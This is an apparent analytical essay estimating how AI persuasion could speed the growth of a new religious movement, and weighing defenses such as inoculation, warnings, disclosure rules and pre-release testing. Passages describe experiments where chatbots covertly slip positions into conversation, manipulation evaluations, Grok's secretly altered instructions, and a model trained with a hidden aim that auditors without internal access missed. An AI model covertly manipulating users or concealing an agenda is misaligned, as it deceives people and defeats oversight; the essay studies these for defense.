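where ln is the natural logarithm. At early Christianity's 40% a decade, this gives the 205 years mentioned earlier. At 100% a decade the answer is 100 years, and at 40% a year it is 20.5 years. A movement with 1,000 members today that grew by 40% every year would still miss the 2046 deadline by about six months. AI would have to raise growth from about 3.4% a year to about 40%, nearly twelvefold, to make that much difference.

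Movements have grown faster than that without AI, but only while they were small. In Stark's table, the Latter-day Saints grew from 280 members at the end of 1830 to 8,835 in 1835, roughly doubling every year. One convert, the preacher Sidney Rigdon, brought in more than a hundred people from his congregation. From 1835 to 1950, the church grew by an average of about 4% a year. AI would therefore matter most if it let a movement keep up its early pace after the first few thousand members.

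### AI against debating champions and fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

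| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them trained for another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

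The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared entirely when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally replied in under a second with 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restricted AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with the size of the effect, whether or not the claims were accurate.

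In the fourth experiment, the AI and 18 fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

Chen, Kalla and Le compared AI with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). They tested seven models, which newer ones have since replaced. A conversation with an AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, and a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. But the advertisement lasted at most a minute, so the AI had more time. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least, but even Grok did better than the advertisement.

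Chen and colleagues cast some doubt on the idea that facts explain why AI is persuasive. Telling models to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT-5 much less persuasive, with no difference overall. Conversations full of sources and numbers changed minds no more than others did. If AI's advantage comes from producing facts quickly, it may be smaller when AI argues for a religion, because few facts can settle questions such as whether someone should pray.

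### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a set topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. It compared overt persuasion, in which the chatbot argues openly for a position, with covert persuasion, in which it slips the position into conversation about something else.

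Researchers built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of the ordinary version's users had one conversation that was openly about basic income.

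The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the question had been on a ballot, the covert persuasion would have changed about 1% of votes and the overt conversation 21%.

Covert persuasion often failed because the subject didn't come up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the altered chatbot had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40% still never saw basic income mentioned. They had chosen it partly because it touches on jobs and money, which people often discuss with chatbots. A new religion would probably come up less often.

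Rarity explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that covert arguments moved the people they reached by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the overt effect. A passing mention is much weaker than a whole conversation. The comparison also favours overt persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas many of the covert mentions were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who'd had an opening for the subject within a day of that survey, the estimate for those reached was 0.14 standard deviations.

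Users of the altered chatbot were also more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that secretly promoted a religion through a popular chatbot would therefore risk losing users for a small effect. A religion's own chatbot could argue openly, so the larger effect is more relevant there, but the chatbot would reach only people who were already curious.

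### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants in their experiments. A median of ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much of it the participants donated.

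Persuasion looks more durable in studies that follow people for only a few weeks, but such studies can easily miss most of the fading. In a side test by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that praised social media moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a 2026 study of moral judgements, found an effect that lasted at least two weeks.

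A movement's chatbot could repeat its arguments, though. Suppose each conversation adds 12.9 points and the total shrinks by the same percentage every month, leaving 1.9 points of a single conversation's effect after ten months. Someone who has one such conversation a year would level off at about 14 points above their original view, measured just after each conversation. Someone who has one a month would level off at about 74. Few people have that much room to move on a 100-point scale, so the effects can't keep adding up like this for long, but nobody has measured how far they do add up. In the covert experiment, people who were likely to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the others weren't persuaded any more than they were. This is weak evidence about daily talks with a chatbot that argues openly, because the conversations in the experiment were few and contained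 only brief mentions.

### From an opinion to a way of life

No experiment has tested whether an AI can bring about a change as demanding as joining the Latter-day Saints. Converts are expected to give a tenth of their income, stop drinking alcohol and coffee, and spend much of Sunday at church, whereas someone who changes their mind about basic income doesn't have to do anything.

Lofland and Stark, in *Becoming a World Saver*, complained that Christian writers used "conversion" for two very different events: a lapsed believer becoming fervent about a religion they already accept, and a change from one religion to another. Other sociologists distinguish a radical change of identity from a milder change called "alternation". Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, classed most cases of people becoming Latter-day Saints as alternation.

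Stark argues that new religions do better when converts can keep much of what they already know. A Christian who joins the Latter-day Saints keeps the Bible and adds the *Book of Mormon*, while one who joins the Hare Krishnas has to replace it with the *Bhagavad Gita*. If AI persuasion produces small changes more easily than large ones, it will help offshoots of familiar religions more than radically new ones.

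Even small actions can be hard to predict from opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the researchers who ran the contest with debaters, compared fifteen combinations of AI model and type of conversation. The combinations that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that changed behaviour most. In a second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour. AI's victory over the debaters is therefore weak evidence of how well it would recruit people.

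The charity experiment is closer to recruitment because people gave real money. But they gave at most £1, which they had just received, and could do so in a moment, whereas a religion needs its members to keep giving for years.

### Conversion through friends and relatives

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Religions, however, mostly grow through social ties. Everton writes in *Networks and Religion* that the nearest thing to a law in the social sciences is that successful religious groups recruit this way. Lofland and Stark found that people tended to join the Moonies when their ties to members came to outweigh their ties to everyone else.

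Stark and William Bainbridge published conversion rates for Mormon missionaries in 1980, which a blog post also called *Networks and Religion* (2014) summarizes. Missionaries converted about 0.1% of the people they approached by knocking on doors and 7 or 8% of the people referred to them. The rate was close to 50% when a Mormon invited a friend or relative home to meet the missionaries.

Friendship can't explain all of this 500-fold difference. People who agree to spend an evening with missionaries are already more interested than people who happen to answer the door, and members probably invite the friends they expect to say yes. The LDS Church's *What Are Nonmembers Interested In?* (1977) reports that 79% of converts already had a Latter-day Saint friend, neighbour or colleague whom they respected. Many people who never converted must have had one too, so the figure would mean more if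 we could compare it with the percentage for them.

Greil and Rudy compared ten studies of how people joined particular groups, including the Hare Krishnas, the Moonies and a UFO cult. They tested seven conditions that Lofland and Stark had proposed, such as personal tension and a turning point in life. Only emotional bonds with members and intensive interaction with them seemed indispensable in every case. Greil and Rudy warn that the ten studies measured the conditions differently and that the groups may not be typical.

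The rule has exceptions. In *Sects & Stats*, Lewis (2014) presents data from several new religions in which friends and relatives weren't always the main first contact, and finds that recruitment changes as a movement ages. Everton mentions a study in which China's illegal house churches found many converts outside their members' social circles, though another study found that 90% of rural Chinese Christians first met the religion through someone they knew. First contact is also a separate step from conversion, since someone may discover a group through a website and join only after making friends in the group.

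Ties also affect who stays. Everton describes a doomsday group in which 14% of the leaders' close relatives left, compared with 25% of more distant relatives and two-thirds of members with no family in the group. Even a successful church has serious trouble keeping converts. Cumorah, a website about Latter-day Saint missionary work, reports that in most of the church's missions outside the United States, only a fifth to a quarter of converts remain active.

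### Whether a chatbot can be one of the friends

Many people already confide in chatbots. In a Pew survey from February 2026, 10% of American adults said they used one for emotional support and 4% for companionship (The Next Web, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). An Elon University poll that asked a broader question found that 27% of Americans took personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots (Newsday).

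Spiritual use is harder to measure. In *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons*, NPR's DeRose (2026) calls these users a small but devoted group. Christianity Daily's *Barna Survey Finds Nearly Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI* (2026) reports a Barna Group study which found that 48% of practising Christians trust AI to help them grow spiritually. But trusting AI to explain a Bible passage is very different from letting it choose one's religion.

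ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) describes a family in Chennai, India, who turned to ChatGPT after a young relative died and a well-known guru gave them a cold answer. They valued that it didn't judge them and was always available. They have since found a kinder human guru, though his time is limited. Some gurus, including Sadhguru and Deepak Chopra, now offer chatbots that answer from their teachings. A movement could use such a chatbot to give every member something like a personal connection with its leader, which may help it keep members. Noreen Herzfeld, a professor at a Christian seminary, told the reporter that spiritual awakening requires physical presence.

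Developers can also adjust how much a chatbot acts as if it wants a relationship with the user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes changing this behavior in small steps without making the model less coherent. In that study, 2,028 British adults talked to different versions every weekday for four weeks. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Even those who hadn't chosen to get emotional support from AI changed their preferences about whom to turn to. So a chatbot can probably become something like a confidant within weeks.

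These ties may not last. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters. About a year later, it surveyed 439 of them again, and 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. Those who kept using AI for companionship tended to have less contact with other people and lower well-being, though the study can't rule out that lonely people were more likely to continue.

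If AI companionship does reduce human contact, it could slow a movement's growth. Everton explains that the Hare Krishnas had to recruit in public places because members had cut their ties with outsiders and had no friends left to convert. A person who spends every evening with a chatbot has the same problem. Spiralism shows that people can adopt a belief through attachment to a chatbot, but not that they will pass it on to friends.

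A human movement relies on its members to recruit, but an AI missionary can reach more people if its owners pay for more computing. About 27 million American adults use chatbots for emotional support. If a movement could speak to all of them and converted 0.1%, the rate for door-to-door missionaries, it would gain 27,000 members. At the 7% rate for referrals, it would gain 1.9 million, of whom perhaps 400,000 would remain active if it kept them no better than the Latter-day Saints do abroad. The result depends almost entirely on whether people respond to the chatbot as they would to a stranger or to someone a friend recommended, and no experiment has tested that. The movement would also have to reach all those people, most of whom use chatbots that other companies control.

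### When AI argues against a movement

AI can also talk people out of beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than that of the overt conversation in their own study. Someone whose friend has just joined a strange new group can ask a chatbot about it and get a list of objections within seconds. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, so most potential recruits have a source of advice outside the movement.

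These trials have the same weakness as the persuasion trials, because participants had agreed to discuss the belief. A committed member may never ask an AI about it. Conspiracy theories also make claims about events, and evidence can contradict those claims, but many religious teachings make no claims of that kind.

AI can strengthen false beliefs as well. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it, and could persuade people in both directions. AI's effect on a movement therefore depends on which chatbot its recruits talk to.

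The chatbots most people use don't seem to try to convert users unless instructed to. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) asked twenty models about leaving one religion for another, and none actively recommended a change, though their answers consistently favoured some changes over others. A slight preference repeated in millions of conversations could help an established religion that the answers favour, but it would do little for a new one that the models have almost no information about.

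The effects of rival movements' persuasion may also cancel out. Someone who hears equally persuasive AIs argue for two different religions could end up believing what they did before. This matters less for a class forecast than for a forecast about one movement, because one of the rivals can still win by reaching more people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to online content varies far more than its persuasiveness, so a movement with an ordinary chatbot and a large audience could beat one with a more persuasive chatbot and few users.

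### From the experiments to a growth rate

To turn these results into a forecast, suppose that a movement of 100 people gains 10 converts a year and loses 6.6 members through death or departure. Its net growth is 3.4% a year, about the rate Stark estimated for early Christianity. Suppose also that willingness to join follows a bell curve, and that the most willing 0.1% of people join when someone approaches them.

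On a bell curve, a small shift in the average greatly changes the share of people at the extreme. Increasing everyone's willingness by 0.36 standard deviations, the effect of one overt conversation, would more than triple the share who join, from 0.1% to 0.32%. If about 15% of the shift remained, as in the ten-month follow-up, the number of converts would rise by only 19%. The covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations would raise it by 12%.

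The table shows how each assumption affects growth and the chance of success by 2046. The chances start from 26%, the earlier estimate for four fast-growing movements per 200 years. The calculation also uses the earlier rule that the number of religions above a given size is proportional to that size to the power of −0.4. So if AI makes every movement *k* times as large, *k*^0.4 times as many should pass a million.

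| Assumption | Converts a year per 100 members | Losses a year per 100 members | Years from 1,000 to a million | Size after 20 years, compared with no AI | Chance by 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 10 | 6.6 | 205 | 1 | 26% |
| Covert persuasion | 11.2 | 6.6 | 155 | 1.3 times | 28% |
| Overt persuasion, mostly faded | 11.9 | 6.6 | 135 | 1.4 times | 29% |
| Overt persuasion that never fades | 32 | 6.6 | 30 | 47 times | 75% |
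| AI halves losses | 10 | 3.3 | 105 | 1.9 times | 32% |
| AI increases losses by a fifth | 10 | 7.9 | 330 | 0.8 times | 24% |

The sizes of the shifts and the rate at which they fade come from the experiments. The rest is guesswork, including the numbers of converts and losses, the bell curve, and the assumption that AI reaches everyone the movement approaches. The biggest guess is that willingness to join a religion shifts as easily as an opinion on basic income. It probably shifts less easily, in which case the rows on persuasion overstate its effect.

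A forecaster who accepts the row for faded persuasion would raise the estimate for 2046 from 26% to about 29%, and the estimate for eventual success from 70% to about 75%. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty, since the 2046 estimate already ranged from 7% to 41%. The 75% in the table would require a persuasive effect that doesn't fade, and the ten-month follow-up gives no reason to expect one. But daily conversations over several years might sustain the effect, so a forecaster should assign some probability to much faster growth.

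The row on losses deserves more attention than it has had. Halving the number of people who leave would help a movement more than a single conversation whose effect mostly fades, and a chatbot that talks to members every day might plausibly halve it. A church could test this by offering a chatbot to a random selection of its new converts for a year, then counting how many in each group still attended.

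## Preparing when the content is unknown

A government that accepts these rough estimates of how likely a large new religion is can work out how much to spend on preparing for one, even though it knows almost nothing about what the religion will teach. Suppose officials accept the 26% chance that at least one religion founded after 2019 has a million adherents by the end of 2046. They guess that one such religion in five would do serious harm, for instance by taking its members' savings or turning them against medicine, and that the harm would cost £5 billion. The expected harm is 0.26 × 0.2 × £5 billion, or £260 million. A programme that cut it by 15% would save £39 million on average, so it is worth funding if it costs less.

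The 26% could be as low as 7% or as high as 41%, which would make the programme worth £10.5 million or £61.5 million. A £5 million programme is therefore worth buying anywhere in that range, and a £100 million programme is not. Officials need a better forecast only if the price falls between £10.5 million and £61.5 million. The programme's value depends just as much on their guess that one religion in five would do serious harm, and counting adherents doesn't improve that guess.

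### One doctrine or any doctrine

Officials also have to choose between funding rebuttals of one particular doctrine and funding a *content-blind measure*, a precaution that does not require knowing what the future ideology will say. One example is teaching people to notice when somebody is manipulating them.

Suppose a rebuttal would cut the harm by 80% if the doctrine it answers is the one that comes, and by nothing otherwise. If that doctrine has a 5% share of the probability, the rebuttal saves 0.05 × 80%, or 4%, on average. A content-blind measure that cuts the harm of any doctrine by 15% saves 15%. For the rebuttal to save more, the doctrine's share *p* has to satisfy

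*p* × 0.80 > 0.15

which means a share above about 19%. A forecaster who spreads probabilities over many known doctrines, and keeps a large share for doctrines nobody has thought of, will rarely give any one of them that much.

Feature forecasts allow an intermediate kind of preparation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the next large movement will teach that AIs are conscious and that, if it does, good public information on the subject would cut the harm by 40%.

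| Measure | Cut in harm when it applies | Chance that it applies | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal of one doctrine | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Information about one likely feature | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Content-blind measure | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| Rebuttal and content-blind measure together | 83% or 15% | 5% or 95% | 18.4% |

All these numbers are invented, and the comparison is between measures that cost the same. If the rebuttal costs a tenth as much as the content-blind measure, it saves more per pound and officials should fund it first.

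Those preparing should also weigh each doctrine by the harm it would do. A doctrine that calls for violence might do ten times as much harm as any other. If it had a 5% chance of arriving, it would account for about 34% of the expected harm, and a rebuttal that worked in 80% of cases would prevent about 28% of the total. Preparing for an unlikely doctrine can therefore make sense if it would be dangerous enough.

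### The parallel with an unknown disease

Epidemic planners face a similar choice. In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) added "Disease X", a placeholder for a pathogen nobody has identified, to its list of priority diseases. For WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), more than 200 scientists reviewed the evidence on 1,652 pathogens, which they grouped into 28 families of viruses and one core group of bacteria. According to CIDRAP's *Global leaders stress importance of broad-based, cooperative research*, the scientists recommended studying whole families, using a prototype pathogen as a guide to each.

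A virus family corresponds to a feature in a forecast of ideologies, and preparing for a whole family has worked at least once. Before 2020, researchers studying the MERS coronavirus had learned how to hold its spike protein in the shape a vaccine needs. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genome of a new coronavirus that nobody had specifically forecast. The American company Moderna applied the same technique and gave its vaccine to a first volunteer about nine weeks later.

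Planners of this kind also fund faster responses. CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognizing a threat. CEPI's *Disease X* describes a tool, still in development, that would support that goal by ranking emerging viruses in nearly real time. A government could likewise keep a small team of researchers, survey staff and writers who could study a new movement within weeks of noticing it. The team would not need to know beforehand what the movement would teach.

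Virologists agree on what a family of viruses is, but there is no agreed list of families of ideologies. A more serious difference is that Disease X would certainly be harmful, whereas a new belief may be true or good. In 1787 twelve men in London founded a society to abolish the British slave trade, and the merchants who profited from that trade saw abolitionism as a dangerous doctrine that was spreading quickly.

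A measure that slows every movement also slows the good ones. Suppose the next large movement has a 70% chance of doing 100 points of harm and a 30% chance of doing 100 points of good. A measure that reduces the effects of any movement by 15% would then prevent an average of 10.5 points of harm (0.7 × 15) and lose 4.5 points of good (0.3 × 15), for a net benefit of 6 points. If good movements were more likely than harmful ones, the same measure would do more harm than good. Content-blind measures therefore have to act on something that harmful movements do more often than good ones, and most proposals target manipulation.

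### Teaching people to notice manipulation

The psychologist William McGuire suggested in 1961 that weak arguments could work like a vaccine. People who practise answering a weak version of an argument should be better at resisting the strong version later. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) distinguishes two uses of this idea. Issue-specific inoculation prepares people for a false claim that is already known. Technique-based inoculation teaches them to recognise methods that many false claims share, such as cherry-picking evidence, so it doesn't require knowing the claim in advance.

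*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a review of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. In five other studies with 7,286 people, participants learned to recognize emotional manipulation but got no better at judging what was true unless the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

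*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes the biggest field test, in which Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed 90-second videos about manipulation to about 5.4 million users as YouTube ads. The team reported in 2022 that viewers who answered a question within a day were about five percentage points better at identifying a manipulation technique. The gain is small, but each view costs very little.

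The benefit of training people to recognize manipulation probably doesn't last. In 2021 Rakoen Maertens and colleagues followed people who had played Bad News, a game in which players learn manipulation techniques by acting as a producer of misinformation. The benefit lasted three months among players whom the researchers tested repeatedly, but faded within about two months among those they did not test in the meantime. A government that wants schoolchildren to be ready for a movement that arrives when they are thirty would have to repeat the lessons and include the repeats in the program's cost.

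*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) points to another practical problem, which is that people may not finish the lesson. Its researchers assigned American adults to five groups, which ranged from one with no briefing to one with a full briefing on the strategies behind misinformation. About 15% of the people in the two groups that learned the strategies dropped out, mostly on the briefing pages, compared with 8% in the others. The researchers calculated that the dropouts didn't reverse the direction of their main results. But the participants were paid to read. Many more people would presumably skip the lesson if they weren't paid, and those who skip it may be the ones who need it most.

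### A warning before the conversation

Most of this research used posts, headlines and videos, which can't reply to people as a chatbot does. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a defence against persuasion by chatbots. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a model instructed to change their minds about a political question. Some first read a few sentences warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side of an issue.

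Without the warning, people's opinions moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The warning cut that change by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 59%. Trust in AI in general fell by less than a point, which could easily be chance.

The second experiment bears most directly on the choice between specific and content-blind measures. Some participants got the general warning, and others also learned which position the AI would argue for. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with about 1,200 people. Knowing the content in advance added little or nothing, at least for a warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues' short warning to AI agents, which made them almost immune to self-spreading beliefs, was also general.

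There are reasons to discount the result. Orchinik and Rand showed the warning immediately before the conversation and measured opinions immediately after it. People who have just read that an AI may manipulate them might also be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds. The experiments didn't test whether the warning weakens the effect of good arguments as well as bad ones, and halving the effect of both isn't clearly an improvement. Someone who builds a chatbot to convert people also has no reason to display the warning.

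Still, the 48% lets us check whether 15% is realistic for a content-blind measure. In the earlier growth model, a movement of 100 people gains 10 converts a year without AI and 11.9 with overt AI persuasion whose effect mostly fades. If a warning halved that effect for everyone, the movement would gain about 11 a year, and after twenty years it would be about 17% smaller than without the warning. If the warning reached only 30% of the people the movement approached, the movement would be about 5% smaller.

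A warning alone is unlikely to cut the harm by 15%, because AI adds little to the growth of a movement that spreads mostly through friends. If a content-blind measure cuts the harm by only 5%, it barely beats the rebuttal's 4%, and a doctrine would need a share of only about 6% for the rebuttal to be the better option. The 80% assumed for the rebuttal is probably far too high as well. If a rebuttal cuts the harm by 30% instead, the required share goes back up to about 17%. The better option depends on how the two effects compare, and nobody has measured either of them for a religion.

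### Testing models before release

Companies can measure how persuasive a model is before they sell it. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study in which researchers recorded people's attitudes and then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group used no AI, another talked to a model instructed to steer them, and the third talked to a model with no explicit instruction to do so. The researchers then measured attitudes again and gave people a chance to act on them.

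*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how often the model tried to manipulate people and, separately, how much they changed, in tests on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. More frequent attempts did not consistently go with larger changes. A company that only searches transcripts for manipulative phrases could therefore pass a model that changes many minds, or fail one that changes few.

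Results from one subject may not carry over to another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that the models that manipulated most in one kind of task weren't the ones that manipulated most in others. None of these tests was about religion, so a company that wanted to know whether its model could recruit for a new faith would have to test that directly. It could invent several doctrines and check whether the model could win people over to any of them, without guessing what the actual doctrine would be. The researchers would need to tell participants afterwards that the faiths were made up.

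Google has done the most to link such tests to decisions about safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to make severe harm likely. When a model approaches the threshold, the company assesses the risk and chooses safeguards, which may include monitoring use and closing accounts. The threshold applies to changes in any belief, whatever its content.

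It also has weaknesses. Google labels it exploratory. The company has a lower threshold that triggers earlier safeguards for biological weapons, but none for manipulation. Google may also accept more risk if a rival has already released an equally capable model with fewer protections, so one careless company can loosen the rule for the others. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticizes the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little external accountability.

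Google gives the "viability of social defenses" as one reason not to demand costlier protection against theft of such a model. Those defences are measures like the lessons and warnings above, which have modest, short-lived effects.

A model might also have a hidden agenda that ordinary tests miss. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. Outside auditors usually can't do more than the fourth team could, so audits for hidden agendas probably need a law or contract that gives auditors more access.

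### Who instructs the chatbot

An audit before release can't catch instructions added later. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions and started publishing them. Users had noticed within hours because the answers were so clumsy, and a subtler instruction might have gone unnoticed for much longer. In the eight-week experiment, however, covert persuasion of this kind moved opinions far less than overt persuasion.

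Existing disclosure laws mostly require a chatbot to reveal that it is a machine. The EU's AI Act is scheduled to require this from August 2026 in cases where it isn't obvious. Since 2019, a Californian law has forbidden people to sell something or influence a vote with a bot that hides what it is, but it doesn't cover recruiting for a religion. Neither law requires a chatbot's owner to name whoever wrote its instructions. The EU already requires political advertisements to name their sponsor, and it could extend that rule to chatbots that promote a cause.

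Orchinik and Rand's result suggests that such a notice wouldn't protect individual users much better than a general warning. But it would let journalists and former members look up who is behind a chatbot, and a movement that runs forty apparently unrelated advice services would have to put its name on all of them. People also stop reading a general warning that appears under every conversation, and may not do the same with a name.

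In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI voluntarily commits not to use its own instructions to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. Outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps that promise.

### Watching for fast-growing groups

Forecasting which movement will succeed is easier once several are growing, so it helps to notice them early. A survey firm could ask a large sample of people every year to name their religion in their own words, and track which answers are becoming more common.

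Most alarms about fast-growing movements would be false. Suppose researchers follow 500 small movements, five of which will eventually reach a million adherents, and flag any that has grown by at least 40% a year for three years. If they flag four of the five and also 5% of the other 495, they will have flagged about 29 movements, and only about 14% of those will reach a million. Researchers could use this rule to decide whom to study, but it is far too inaccurate for deciding whom to arrest.

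Survey answers can also be jokes. In the 2001 census of England and Wales, about 390,000 people gave their religion as Jedi, after the knights in *Star Wars*, following an email campaign that urged them to. A naive alarm would have flagged the sudden appearance of a large new faith. By 2011 the number had fallen by more than half. A follow-up question about whether people meet other believers or give money would have exposed the joke.

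It matters a great deal who runs the warning system. In April 1999 about 10,000 followers of Falun Gong gathered outside the Chinese leadership's compound in Beijing to protest against their treatment. The government, surprised by their numbers and organization, banned the movement three months later and imprisoned many of its members. An earlier warning would only have let the government act sooner. The information would be safer with university researchers or a charity such as Inform, which already keeps a database of new religions, than with a police force. The researchers or charity could publish totals without naming members.

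### What law and company rules forbid in late 2026

The broadest legal rule is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

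A chatbot that hides its purpose and gets lonely people to sign over their savings to a church would probably meet these conditions, but one that openly says it speaks for the church and argues honestly would not, even if it converted millions. A harder case is a chatbot that secretly changes what people believe about the soul without leading them to act in a way that hurts them. The ban probably doesn't apply there, because it requires both a decision and harm. The Act therefore doesn't cover most religious persuasion, including some that many people would call manipulative.

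In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. In October 2026 it announced, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that it had reorganized the document around five values. One of them is human agency, meaning people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with an earlier one and found the "red line" principles, including the ban on manipulation, unchanged. He also quotes a new passage warning that a model undermines a person's agency if it privately decides what they "really" want. A chatbot that decided by itself that a user needed saving would clearly go against that warning.

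But a developer can still build a model that promotes an ideology. OpenAI's models should approach questions objectively by default, though users and developers may explicitly ask them to take a side (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Most of the Model Spec's rules are defaults of this kind (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). So a new church could tell the model to argue for its doctrine, and OpenAI would have to judge when arguing with millions of people becomes manipulation at scale. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

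Company rules bind only people who use that company's service, so a movement can avoid them by downloading an open model, removing its safeguards and running it on its own computers. The EU's ban would still cover such a chatbot if the movement used it in Europe, but regulators would have to find the chatbot before they could enforce the ban.

### The objection from freedom of belief

A rule that never mentions doctrine can still be used mainly against unpopular doctrines, because people with power tend to see persuasion as manipulation when it threatens them. When religions were new, their neighbours often considered them frauds. Pliny executed Christians for following what he considered a curable superstition. If officials had had good content-blind measures in 1787 or 1830, they might well have used them against the abolitionists or the Latter-day Saints.

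Even a fair-minded judge would have been suspicious of the abolitionists, who handed out medallions of a kneeling man in chains and printed a diagram of a ship packed with slaves. The YouTube videos taught people to distrust emotional language, among other techniques, and a viewer who applied that lesson mechanically might have dismissed one of the best-justified campaigns in history. Better lessons would teach people to ask whether the emotion fits the facts, as it did in the abolitionists' case.

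Defenders of these measures reply that rules can target deception and leave belief alone. A court can decide whether a recruiter lied about whom he worked for without deciding whether God exists. In California in the 1980s, two former members of the Unification Church sued it because its recruiters had denied any connection with it when they invited them to stay. The state's supreme court ruled in 1988, without taking a view on the church's theology, that freedom of religion didn't protect it from a claim of fraud over that lie.

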